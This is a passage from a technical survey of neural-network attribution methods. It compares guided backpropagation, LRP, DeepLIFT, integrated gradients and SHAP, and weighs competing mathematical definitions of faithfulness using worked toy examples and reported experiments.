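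Guided backpropagation redraws the image patch because it adds weight vectors of active units and never subtracts them, and a unit is active only if its weight vector points towards the patch it reads. For example, if eight weight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle and the input lies along one of them, three point towards the input, and their sum has exactly the input's direction. The ordinary gradient adds some active vectors and subtracts others, which leaves noise in a random network. The class affects which vectors guided backpropagation adds, but with many filters their average is nearly the same for every class.

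The extension to trained networks is less rigorous. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters let only some patches through, such as those with edges, and that this selection hardly depends on the class. Their experiments support this. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the gradient maps for two random classes differed much more than the guided maps. When they altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", the guided map barely changed.

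Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for the z⁺ rule. In each layer, this rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends 3/4 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 1/4 to the other. If one class starts with relevances (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), one layer turns them into (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4). After ten layers, both are (0.500, 0.500) to three decimal places.

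Their theorem states that an infinite product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector in the same direction. The results can then differ only in scale, and software usually removes that difference by rescaling the map before displaying it. The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, so it matters how quickly the product approaches rank one. Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 images by starting with random relevances at the top of two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and comparing their directions at the bottom. For most modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions.

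LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. Negative shares can keep classes apart. In the small example, shares of 3/2 and −1/2 would double the gap between the two classes at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance no longer mixed, it converged as well. But negative shares don't always prevent convergence, since the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged. Integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value don't modify the backward pass, so they cannot fail in this way. When a method avoids this failure, the upper layers can affect its scores, but the scores may still be wrong.

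A common remedy uses LRP-0 in the top layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. The maps then change with the class, but Sixt and Landgraf point out that the upper layers can only brighten or dim coarse blocks of a fixed picture, with 64 blocks if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 locations.

A map can also highlight the right object without explaining the answer. Leila Arras and colleagues found that the z⁺ rule picks out the object that a question about an image refers to. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but the map looked the same when they explained a wrong answer instead of the correct one. The question enters this network below the final layers and changes the activations there, so it can affect the map even though which answer is being explained cannot.

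Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for both kinds of rule. They extend the input-recovery theorem to the z⁺ rule, for one hidden layer whose random weights favour no direction. They also dispute the rank-one account, because the maps lost much of their content when most of the weights in the top layers were deleted instead of randomised. This test is weaker than it looks, since deleting most weights tends to produce the zero and orthogonal columns that the rank-one theorem excludes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which input information the network uses, rather than scoring the inputs. On that reading the maps may be useful, but they would not be attributions of a particular output.

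### Two networks that compute the same function

LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores to networks that never disagree about a prediction. When x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values often do, these two networks have the same output:

A: ReLU(ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

B: ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2)

At (1, 1) both output 1. With a zero baseline for DeepLIFT and IG, the scores are:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
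|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (same as Gradient×Input) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| z⁺ rule | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |

Network A is the two-layer network for which DeepLIFT and IG gave different attributions earlier. DeepLIFT does not account for the hidden unit rising twice as steeply as x₁ once it switches on. DeepLIFT Rescale satisfies all three of Deng and colleagues' principles, so those principles do not guarantee implementation invariance.

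The z⁺ rule can even assign relevance to a feature that has no effect. For nonnegative inputs, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)) equals x₁. At (1, 1), the z⁺ rule ignores the subtracted term and gives (1/2, 1/2), whereas it gives (1, 0) for a network that computes x₁ directly.

A defender of these rules can reply that the two networks work differently inside, and that a faithful explanation should show this. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness supports this reply, since it refers to the model's reasoning process. The position is reasonable for an engineer debugging the network, but harder to defend to a loan applicant, who would be given different reasons for refusal if the lender replaced network A with network B. The defender must also say which facts about the computation the scores should reflect, because otherwise any difference between two networks could be used to justify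 any difference between their scores.

### Transformers and the backward game

Transformers break the conservation of relevance in attention layers, because their weights depend on the input, and in normalisation layers, because they rescale features by statistics of those same features. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), most LRP variants for transformers treat the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants and pass relevance only through the values that attention combines. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

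Treating a factor as a constant ignores how the inputs affect that factor. In the running example g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, if x₁² represents an attention weight and x₂ the value, holding the weight fixed gives the scores (0, 1). These add up to the output, but they explain g only for a given value of x₁². A word that matters because it directs attention to other words could therefore receive no relevance.

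*Playing the Network Backward* reinterprets the αβ rules in terms of a two-player game. It builds on an earlier proof that the output of a ReLU network is the value of such a game. The players move backward from the output, and at each unit they stop or choose an input to visit next. In the version for LRP, a player chooses an input with probability proportional to its contribution. In the three-input unit above, the positive route leads to x₁ with probability 3/4 and to x₂ with probability 1/4. The negative route leads to x₃, and the opponent moves next. The parameters α and β weight the two routes. The main theorem is that the LRP-αβ score of a feature equals f(x) times the difference between the players' weighted visits to it. A second theorem recovers the gradient from a related game, and a third covers attention with the attention weights held fixed.

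This is an advance, because Deep Taylor had left the general αβ rule without a derivation. But the theorem holds for every α and β, so it doesn't determine which values to use. The paper calls its results representation theorems and acknowledges that other games may describe the same network.

In its experiments, the researchers also randomised a network from the top down. The distribution of routes quickly became almost as different from the original as in a fully random network, but the maps kept some of their structure. Adding up the routes into one score per feature, which is all that users see, therefore loses information about the weights.

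On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a tuned version of the game placed 71.1% of its attribution inside the object, compared with 64.4% for the best existing method. The exact αβ rule, to which the theorem applies, reached only 50.9%. The tuned version did worse than AttnLRP on pixel flipping (7.48 against 6.43, lower is better), a faithfulness test that removes the top-scored pixels and tracks the output. The experiments therefore support using the game to design maps that locate objects, but they give no evidence that those maps are more faithful.

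### The missing guarantee for a whole network

On ReLU networks, the LRP-0 scores for the whole network equal Gradient×Input. For the other rules, the main guarantee that carries over from single layers to the whole network is conservation, which fixes only the sum of the scores. The z⁺ rule, for example, conserves relevance at each layer but loses almost all information about which class is being explained.

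DeepLIFT comes closer to a stronger guarantee. Sarpong and Commey note that its Rescale rule approaches IG as the change from baseline to input shrinks. Over a small enough change, usually no unit switches on or off, and both methods multiply the slope by the change. With a black baseline, many units switch, and the methods can differ, as they do in network A. There is still no bound on how this gap grows with depth and with the number of units that switch. Showing that the scores reflect the computation would require a different theorem, which would have to define a property of the computation without using the backward rule and then prove that the scores recover it through every layer.

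## Competing mathematical definitions of faithfulness

Most proposed definitions of faithfulness compare the attribution scores with how the model's output responds to changes in the input. The definitions differ in which changes to make and what the scores should predict about their effects on the output.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the average squared error when the scores predict changes in the output. They subtract a random perturbation I from the input:

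INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

The product I·φ = I₁φ₁ + … + Iₙφₙ is the predicted drop in output, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. Each score φᵢ is the predicted change in output per unit of change in feature i, so we multiply it by the feature's distance from the baseline before comparing it with a Shapley value. In the running example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, both distances are 1.

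The other two measures evaluate a set R of features, such as the k features with the highest scores. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for text classifiers, with f as the probability of the predicted class:

SUFF(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R)

COMP(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency is low when R alone supports the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high when the prediction drops sharply without R. For g, x₁ alone gives a value of 1 on both measures, which is the worst possible sufficiency and the best possible comprehensiveness. Both measures use only the ranking of the attribution scores, so the attributions (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) get identical results.

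Yeh and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input moves within a small radius. A constant explanation has zero sensitivity and contains no information about the model, so low sensitivity is not evidence of faithfulness.

### The scores that minimise infidelity

Because infidelity is a squared error, minimising it is a least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives the solution in the form used by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*:

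φ* = E[ I Iᵀ ]⁻¹ · E[ I · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

The first factor is the inverse of a matrix that holds the average products IᵢIⱼ, and the solution is unique when this inverse exists. For a linear model, the formula then returns the weights under every distribution of I. For any other model, the answer can change with the distribution, as it does for g:

- Delete x₁ or x₂, with equal probability. Each deletion lowers the output by 1, so the best scores are (1, 1), the same as occlusion.
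- Delete x₁, x₂ or both, with equal probability. All three deletions lower the output by 1. The least-squares equations are 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 2 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 2, so the best scores are (2/3, 2/3).
- Lower one feature by a small amount ε. The output falls by 2ε − ε² for x₁ and by ε for x₂. Dividing by ε gives (2 − ε, 1), which approaches the gradient (2, 1) as ε shrinks.

If deleting both features is w times as likely as deleting x₁ alone or x₂ alone, the best score for each feature is (1 + w)/(1 + 2w). As w grows, this falls from 1, the occlusion score, towards 1/2, the Shapley value. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient, occlusion and the Shapley value are each optimal for a suitable choice of perturbations. If the perturbation always moves the whole input to the baseline, the matrix has no inverse, and every attribution that satisfies completeness has zero infidelity.

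The same dependence affects comparisons between existing methods. These are the infidelities of the four standard attributions of g:

| Perturbation | Gradient×Input (2, 1) | Occlusion (1, 1) | Shapley value (1/2, 1/2) | IG (2/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one feature | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Delete one or both, equal weights | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Always delete both | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
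| Tiny change in one feature (error divided by ε²) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.11 |

Yeh and colleagues write the optimum as a weighted average of IG over the perturbations, but they note that any method satisfying completeness can replace IG in the formula.

In the second row, no pair of scores can bring the infidelity below 1/9, because two numbers cannot fit all three drops. A third score for the interaction between x₁ and x₂ would solve this, since scores of 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair make every prediction exact. Wang and colleagues use a richer surrogate for a similar reason. They explain graph neural networks, whose layers pass information along the edges of a graph, and prove that with more than one such layer the output is not even locally linear in the edge strengths. They report errors up to a thousand times smaller than those of earlier methods, although they fitted their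 surrogate to minimise the same kind of error.

### No free lunch

Each perturbation distribution has its own optimal attribution, and Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that no single attribution does well under all of them unless the model is as simple as its explanation. In their local approximation framework, explanations are simple models fitted to f. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any such model can achieve over the whole input space. Their theorem is that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, it has an error of at least d somewhere in another.

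The proof uses the input where the explanation's error is largest. By the definition of d, that error is at least d, so the explanation fails in any neighbourhood containing this input.

For g on the unit square, the interaction effect gives a lower bound on d. Every linear function L, with or without a constant, satisfies L(1, 1) − L(1, 0) − L(0, 1) + L(0, 0) = 0, while the same combination for g equals 1. The same combination of the errors g − L therefore equals 1, so at least one of the four errors is 1/4 or more in absolute value.

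The bad neighbourhood may be far from the input or contain no realistic data. The theorem rules out an explanation that is best in every neighbourhood, but a given neighbourhood can still have a best one. When f is linear, d is zero and one explanation fits everywhere.

Han and colleagues use this exception to choose between methods. They argue that a good method should recover f if f belongs to the class of simple models. On continuous data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights of a linear model and pass, while IG, occlusion and KernelSHAP return weights multiplied by inputs and fail. This is mostly a difference of units, and they acknowledge that a small change to the loss function lets IG pass. Their objection to deletion methods is more serious. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so changing x from 1 to 0 to delete the feature leaves the output the same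 and doesn't show how it varies in between.

Their 2022 experiment illustrates the theorem. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, then altered the lowest-ranked features, which should barely change the predictions. When they replaced those features with zeros, IG, Gradient×Input, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of perturbation largely decided which methods did best. The deletion proof for linear models in *Back to the Baseline* has the same pattern.

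### When only the gradient is faithful

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, reach a more definite conclusion. They call scores s locally quantitatively faithful if, for every small change h in the input,

f(x + h) = f(x) + h·s + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ approaches 0 as h shrinks

They prove that for a differentiable model, the gradient is the only attribution that meets this condition. In the running example, raising x₁ from 1 to 1 + h raises the output by 2h + h². The gradient's score of 2 leaves an error of h², which becomes negligible relative to h as h approaches 0. The IG score of 2/3 leaves an error of 4h/3 + h², whose ratio to h approaches 4/3.

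The theorem depends on requiring the error to shrink faster than the change in the input. Without this requirement, every set of scores would pass, since both sides of the equation approach f(x) anyway. The full condition is the textbook definition of a derivative, with s in place of the gradient, so the proof is correct but its conclusion is built into the definition of faithfulness. Similarly, a definition that required exact predictions when a single feature moves to its baseline would make occlusion the only faithful method. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that one could quantify a feature's impact differently.

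They also define a weaker, qualitative condition: a small increase in a feature must raise the output if the feature's score is positive and lower it if the score is negative. The sign of a faithful score then cannot contradict the sign of the gradient. This condition excludes very little. All four attributions of g satisfy it, and so does (0, 0), because scores of zero are unrestricted. A stricter version that also covers zero scores is sometimes impossible to satisfy. For example, if a model computes x², its output rises whether x increases or decreases from 0, so no sign describes the effect of x there.

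In 2022, Potyka and colleagues compared attributions with the weights of logistic regression models on three datasets. The average rank correlation was 1.000 for the gradient on all three, at least 0.976 for LIME, and between −0.073 and 0.272 for SHAP. These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to the model's weights, so the gradient's perfect correlation was guaranteed. SHAP scores depend on both a feature's weight and how far its value lies from its average, so they should not rank features by weight alone.

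A gradient can also leave the model's behaviour elsewhere almost unconstrained. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers the class of all polynomials. For any finite set of other points and any labels assigned to them, some polynomial fits those labels and still has the given output and gradient at x. The gradient becomes informative if we know the slopes are bounded and change slowly. For example, if the slope in some direction is 2 and changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, the output must be higher after any move of less than 1 unit in that direction. A useful guarantee for the gradient therefore needs a bound on the model's curvature, which Potyka and colleagues' definition doesn't provide.

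### How the measures reverse each other's rankings

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict by building one model with four features, each present or absent. The model's output is 20 when all four are present. Deleting only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity depends on these single deletions, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on the two highest-scoring features.

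| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output. The conflict comes from interactions between features. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but it implies that deleting features 3 and 4 together should lower the output by 2 + 1 = 3, whereas the output actually falls by 19.

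In a model without interactions, sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot conflict in this way, because the two values add up to f(x) − f(x′) for every set R, so improving one improves the other. The true effects of the features would also have zero infidelity and identify the best set of any given size. The proof shows that reversals are possible but does not establish how often they occur in trained networks. The case without interactions suggests that they should matter most where interactions are strong.

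### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues then ask why the measures differ. They describe each measure by three choices: which inputs to compare with x, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. Infidelity compares x with x − I, penalises the squared prediction error and takes the mean. Comprehensiveness compares x only with a copy that has the selected features removed, and counts a fall in the output as favourable. The area over the perturbation curve, a common measure for image classifiers, also counts a fall as favourable but averages it over progressively larger deletions. Shanklin and colleagues reproduce eight measures exactly in this form.

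An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but a list of important features can be interpreted in more than one way, so faithfulness is incompletely specified. The list could mean that the prediction depends on those features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those features are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Either can be true when the other is false, so neither measure is a faulty version of the other.

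Potyka and colleagues defend something closer to a single correct definition, at least for differentiable models with continuous inputs. For these models they recommend the gradient, and they have a good reply to the complaint that gradients are noisy. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation should change too, because it should describe the model, not what the user expects. Their definition also doesn't require choosing a baseline or a perturbation distribution.

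But it avoids that choice by considering only vanishingly small changes, and many users need to know about larger ones. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo that uses Shapley values to select the reasons given for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet removing either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than removing either named one. If the entry for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

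Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and neither gets any credit. The setting helps with the choice of reference but does not determine how to divide an interaction. The official interpretation of the American rules lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method, while the bank's illustration used a much stronger profile.

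The incompleteness view therefore explains more of the evidence, since every uniqueness result in this area begins by choosing which input changes count. The argument is weaker where it relies on Shanklin and colleagues' finding that all eight measures share a standard of accuracy, agreement with the model's outputs, because their framework admits only measures that use outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which refers to the model's reasoning process, would be a rival standard that the framework cannot rule out.

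### Deletion, retraining and random weights

The best-known fault of deletion tests is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and a network computes x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)². On real data the second term is zero and the output is x₁. At (1, 1), setting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 6, so the correct score for x₂ under a deletion test would be −5. That score is accurate for the function as a whole but irrelevant to real data. This is another form of the dispute over marginal and conditional replacement.

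In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the top-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model has been trained on inputs with missing features, but it is no longer the model that the scores explained. ROAR therefore measures whether the deleted features hold information that the remaining ones lack. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the original model uses only x₁, a model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then count x₁ as unimportant, even though it is the only feature the original model used.

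A third kind of test, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a "sanity check", replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. The test can mislead in both directions:

- A similar map is not always a failure. With a black baseline, Gradient×Input and IG give every black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the picture can survive. A random convolutional network also still combines neighbouring pixels, and a faithful map of it may resemble a map of the trained network.
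- A different map is not evidence of faithfulness. A method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass.

### Two measurements from 2026

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) applied deletion and weight randomisation to networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. The study compared the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT on six network variants and 128 problems with 50 customers each. Altering the highest-scoring location changed the network's next stop in roughly half of the steps. Averaged over the six variants, the three methods differed by at most 0.02 on this measure.

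The methods nevertheless highlighted different features. For the networks with a standard attention encoder, the gradient put about 60% of its attribution on capacity and demand, while IG put its largest share, over 40%, on delivery time windows. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to the running state of the route. Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the deletion test added up the scores of each location's features and then altered whole locations. It therefore tested which customer mattered, not which kind of constraint mattered, which is where the methods differed.

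The randomisation test in the same study compared how often deletion changed the next stop in trained and random networks. For the attention encoder, the rate was 0.47 in the trained network and 0.27 in the random one. For a graph-based encoder, the rates were 0.49 and 0.12. Afifi attributes part of the attention encoder's result to its architecture rather than its training. But the rate also depends on how easily each network's choice of next stop changes when any location is altered. Deleting random locations from the trained network's input would separate the two explanations.

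*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attributions to the internal features of a language model, GPT-2 Small. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations of one layer as a list of features, here 32,768, with only a few active at a time. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and computed attributions for the probes. To measure a feature's actual effect, they increased its activation inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

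For the nonlinear probe, across 116 features, the rank correlations were:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP, IG and Gradient×Input with one another | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| The three methods with the size of the effect | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| The three methods with the direction of the effect | −0.16 to −0.03 |

After correction for multiple tests, the correlations with size were statistically significant for SHAP and IG, but no correlation with direction was. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace measuring effects. The table supports this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the attributions were unfaithful to what they explained. The scores described the probe, while the effects were measured in GPT-2's output, and a feature that helps a probe recognise sentiment does not necessarily influence the next word.

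The near-zero correlations with direction are also partly an artifact of how the scores are calculated, most clearly for the linear probe. A feature's overall score there is its weight times the difference between its average activation on 2,000 test sentences and on 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the size and sign of that difference are mostly sampling noise. The linear probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. SHAP scores for single sentences did better than the averages, but when Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the effects of switching off active features, the correlations with direction were still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one.

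## Whether explanations have a ground truth

We can check an attribution against facts about the data, such as whether older patients are more likely to have a disease, or against facts about the model, such as whether its output changes when we enter a different age. An attribution can match one kind of fact and not the other, even if the model never makes an error.

### A useful feature that carries no information

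Suppose one sensor records a signal y, which is 1 or −1, mixed with noise, and a second sensor records only the noise:

x₁ = y + noise

x₂ = noise

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly, but only by using x₂, which alone carries no information about y. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

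Let the noise be −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever y is. When y is 1 and the noise is −2, the input is (−1, −2) and the output is 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, occlusion and IG with a zero baseline; marginal Shapley value | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pattern (covariance of each feature with the output) | 1 | 0 |

The methods in the first row give the suppressor the larger score and the only informative feature a negative one. The conditional Shapley value splits the credit equally because neither number alone changes the expected output. x₁ = −1 is equally likely with y = 1 and y = −1, so determining y requires both numbers. Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, gives x₂ a score of zero because the noise doesn't vary with the output.

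In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a more general case, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The gradient, LIME, IG, counterfactual explanations and both forms of SHAP all assigned the suppressor a nonzero score. Their formula for IG is wrong, since on a linear model IG equals the weight times the distance from the baseline, but the correct formula also gives a nonzero score whenever x₂ differs from its baseline. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor, because its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The methods that assigned it zero, including Pattern, all use statistics of the data as well as the model.

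### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Haufe and colleagues think a nonzero score for x₂ is a failure. They require a method to have the statistical association property, meaning that it may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with y. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had defined importance this way and found that many popular methods performed poorly by that standard on artificial data.

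Haufe and colleagues start from how people use attributions. Doctors compare the highlighted features with medical knowledge, scientists look for new associations, and planners look for something to change. All of them assume that a feature with a high score is related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly conclude that age affects the disease or that the model is faulty. Haufe and colleagues add that faithfulness tests do not reveal the problem. Deleting x₂ makes the predictions worse, so a method that highlights x₂ scores well on a deletion test.

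One reply is that an attribution should explain the model, and the model does use x₂. An engineer who removed x₂ because it scored zero would cut a perfect model's accuracy to at most two-thirds, the best possible using x₁ alone. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) likewise separates whether an explanation is faithful from whether it gives good reasons for the answer.

Janzing and colleagues distinguished real features from the numbers entered into a model, which resolves part of this dispute. If the real noise rises by 1, both sensor readings rise by 1 and the output stays the same. Raising only the number entered for x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. So x₂ is relevant only to the second change.

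The association property also excludes features that it should allow. Suppose y is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Neither bit alone is associated with y, so a method with this property could not mark either as important, even though the two bits together determine y. Haufe and colleagues mention that people hope to use attributions to discover diseases that depend on complex interactions between genes, and a method with this property could miss those genes. A natural fix is to count a feature if it is associated with y once the other features are known. This admits both bits, but it also admits the suppressor, because x₂ reveals y once we know x₁. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of importance needs further work for nonlinear problems.

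The suppressor example is therefore a strong reason not to draw conclusions about the world from a model's attributions, but a weaker reason to call those attributions incorrect. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, depending on what someone wants to know.

### Several true explanations of one model

Choosing to explain the model does not determine a single answer either. The function x₁ OR x₂ outputs 1 if either of its two binary inputs is 1, or both are. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the value function v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

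Another kind of explanation is a sufficient subset, a set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break this guarantee. For OR at (1, 1), {x₁} and {x₂} are both minimal sufficient subsets.

| Function at (1, 1) | Shapley value | Occlusion | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | {x₁} and {x₂} |
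| x₁ AND x₂ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) | {x₁, x₂} |

All of these entries describe the functions correctly. The Shapley values are the same for OR and AND at this input, but the sufficient subsets differ, since one feature is enough for OR while AND needs both. The full list of minimal sufficient subsets is unique, but a method that returns only one must choose between {x₁} and {x₂} for OR, and the function gives no reason to prefer either.

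Camburu shows the same conflict in an imaginary model that rates film reviews. It gives 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For a review that contains both "good" and "nice", the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", but "nice" alone is enough for the rating of 0.7. For a review with "nice" and "very good", "nice" has a much higher Shapley value (0.367) than "very" (0.116), although the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". Her definition of sufficiency is weaker than the one above, because it only requires the rating to stay the same when the other words are removed. Under the stricter definition, "nice" would not be enough in the first review, since replacing other words with "very good" would raise the rating.

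Sufficient subsets can also leave out words that affected the calculation. Another of her models adds up the ratings of different aspects of a beer and caps the total at 1. A review that praises the appearance (1), likes the smell (0.6) and dislikes the taste (−0.6) gets 1. The words about appearance are enough to produce that score, so the minimal subset omits the words about smell and taste, whose ratings cancel out. The Shapley value gives credit to the words for all three aspects but doesn't make the cancellation clear. Camburu concludes that in such cases neither explanation gives a complete picture. She also criticises published comparisons that treat the two kinds of method as if they had the same target.

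### Scores for features that no sufficient subset contains

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva used this difference to argue against SHAP. In papers from 2023 onward, they showed that SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that is in no minimal sufficient subset, and a zero score to a feature that is in one. They averaged the output over all possible inputs with equal weight, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree and correlation between features cannot explain the result.

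The OR function shows the milder problem. At (1, 0), fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1, and {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient subset. The SHAP scores are 3/8 for x₁ and −1/8 for x₂. We can defend the second score because learning that x₂ is 0 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2.

A small decision tree shows the more serious problem. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs 4 if x₂ is 0 and 0 if x₂ is 1. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 alone guarantees it.

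| Features known | Expected output | Output guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/2 | No |
| x₁ | 1 | Yes |
| x₂ | 1/2 | No |
| both | 1 | Yes |

The expected output falls by 1/2 if we learn x₁ first and rises by 1/2 if we learn it second. These changes cancel, so x₁ gets a SHAP score of 0 and x₂ gets −1/2, even though knowing x₁ is enough to determine the output and x₂ then makes no difference.

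This does not violate Shapley's axioms, but someone who reads a score of zero as "this feature did not matter" would be badly misled.

In 2024, Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. One version sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient subset and 0 otherwise. For the tree, this gives scores of (1, 0). For OR, it gives scores of (1/2, 1/2) at input (1, 1) and (1, 0) at input (1, 0).

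With this value function, a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient subset gets a score of zero. Suppose i is such a feature and S ∪ {i} is sufficient for some set S. Then S ∪ {i} contains a minimal sufficient subset, which lies inside S because it cannot include i. So S was already sufficient, and i is a dummy because adding it never changes v. Every feature that belongs to a minimal sufficient subset gets a positive score, because removing it from that subset changes v from 1 to 0 and adding a feature never lowers v.

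The repair removes the conflict by dividing credit for guaranteeing the output, but it ignores the size of each feature's effect. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ with binary features at (1, 1), both features must stay fixed to guarantee an output of 4, so the repaired scores are (1/2, 1/2). SHAP scores keep the coefficients' ratio of 3 to 1. The dispute is therefore about which value function to use, which Shapley's theorem does not determine.

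### Benchmarks with known answers

Several research groups have tried to avoid these arguments by building cases in which they know the right explanation in advance. One way is to design a dataset and train a network on it, but the network may not use the features the designers intended. *AttributionLab* demonstrates this with a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images perfectly, but did no better than chance when it saw only the central objects. Although two images are not a realistic dataset, this example shows that perfect accuracy does not reveal which features a network uses.

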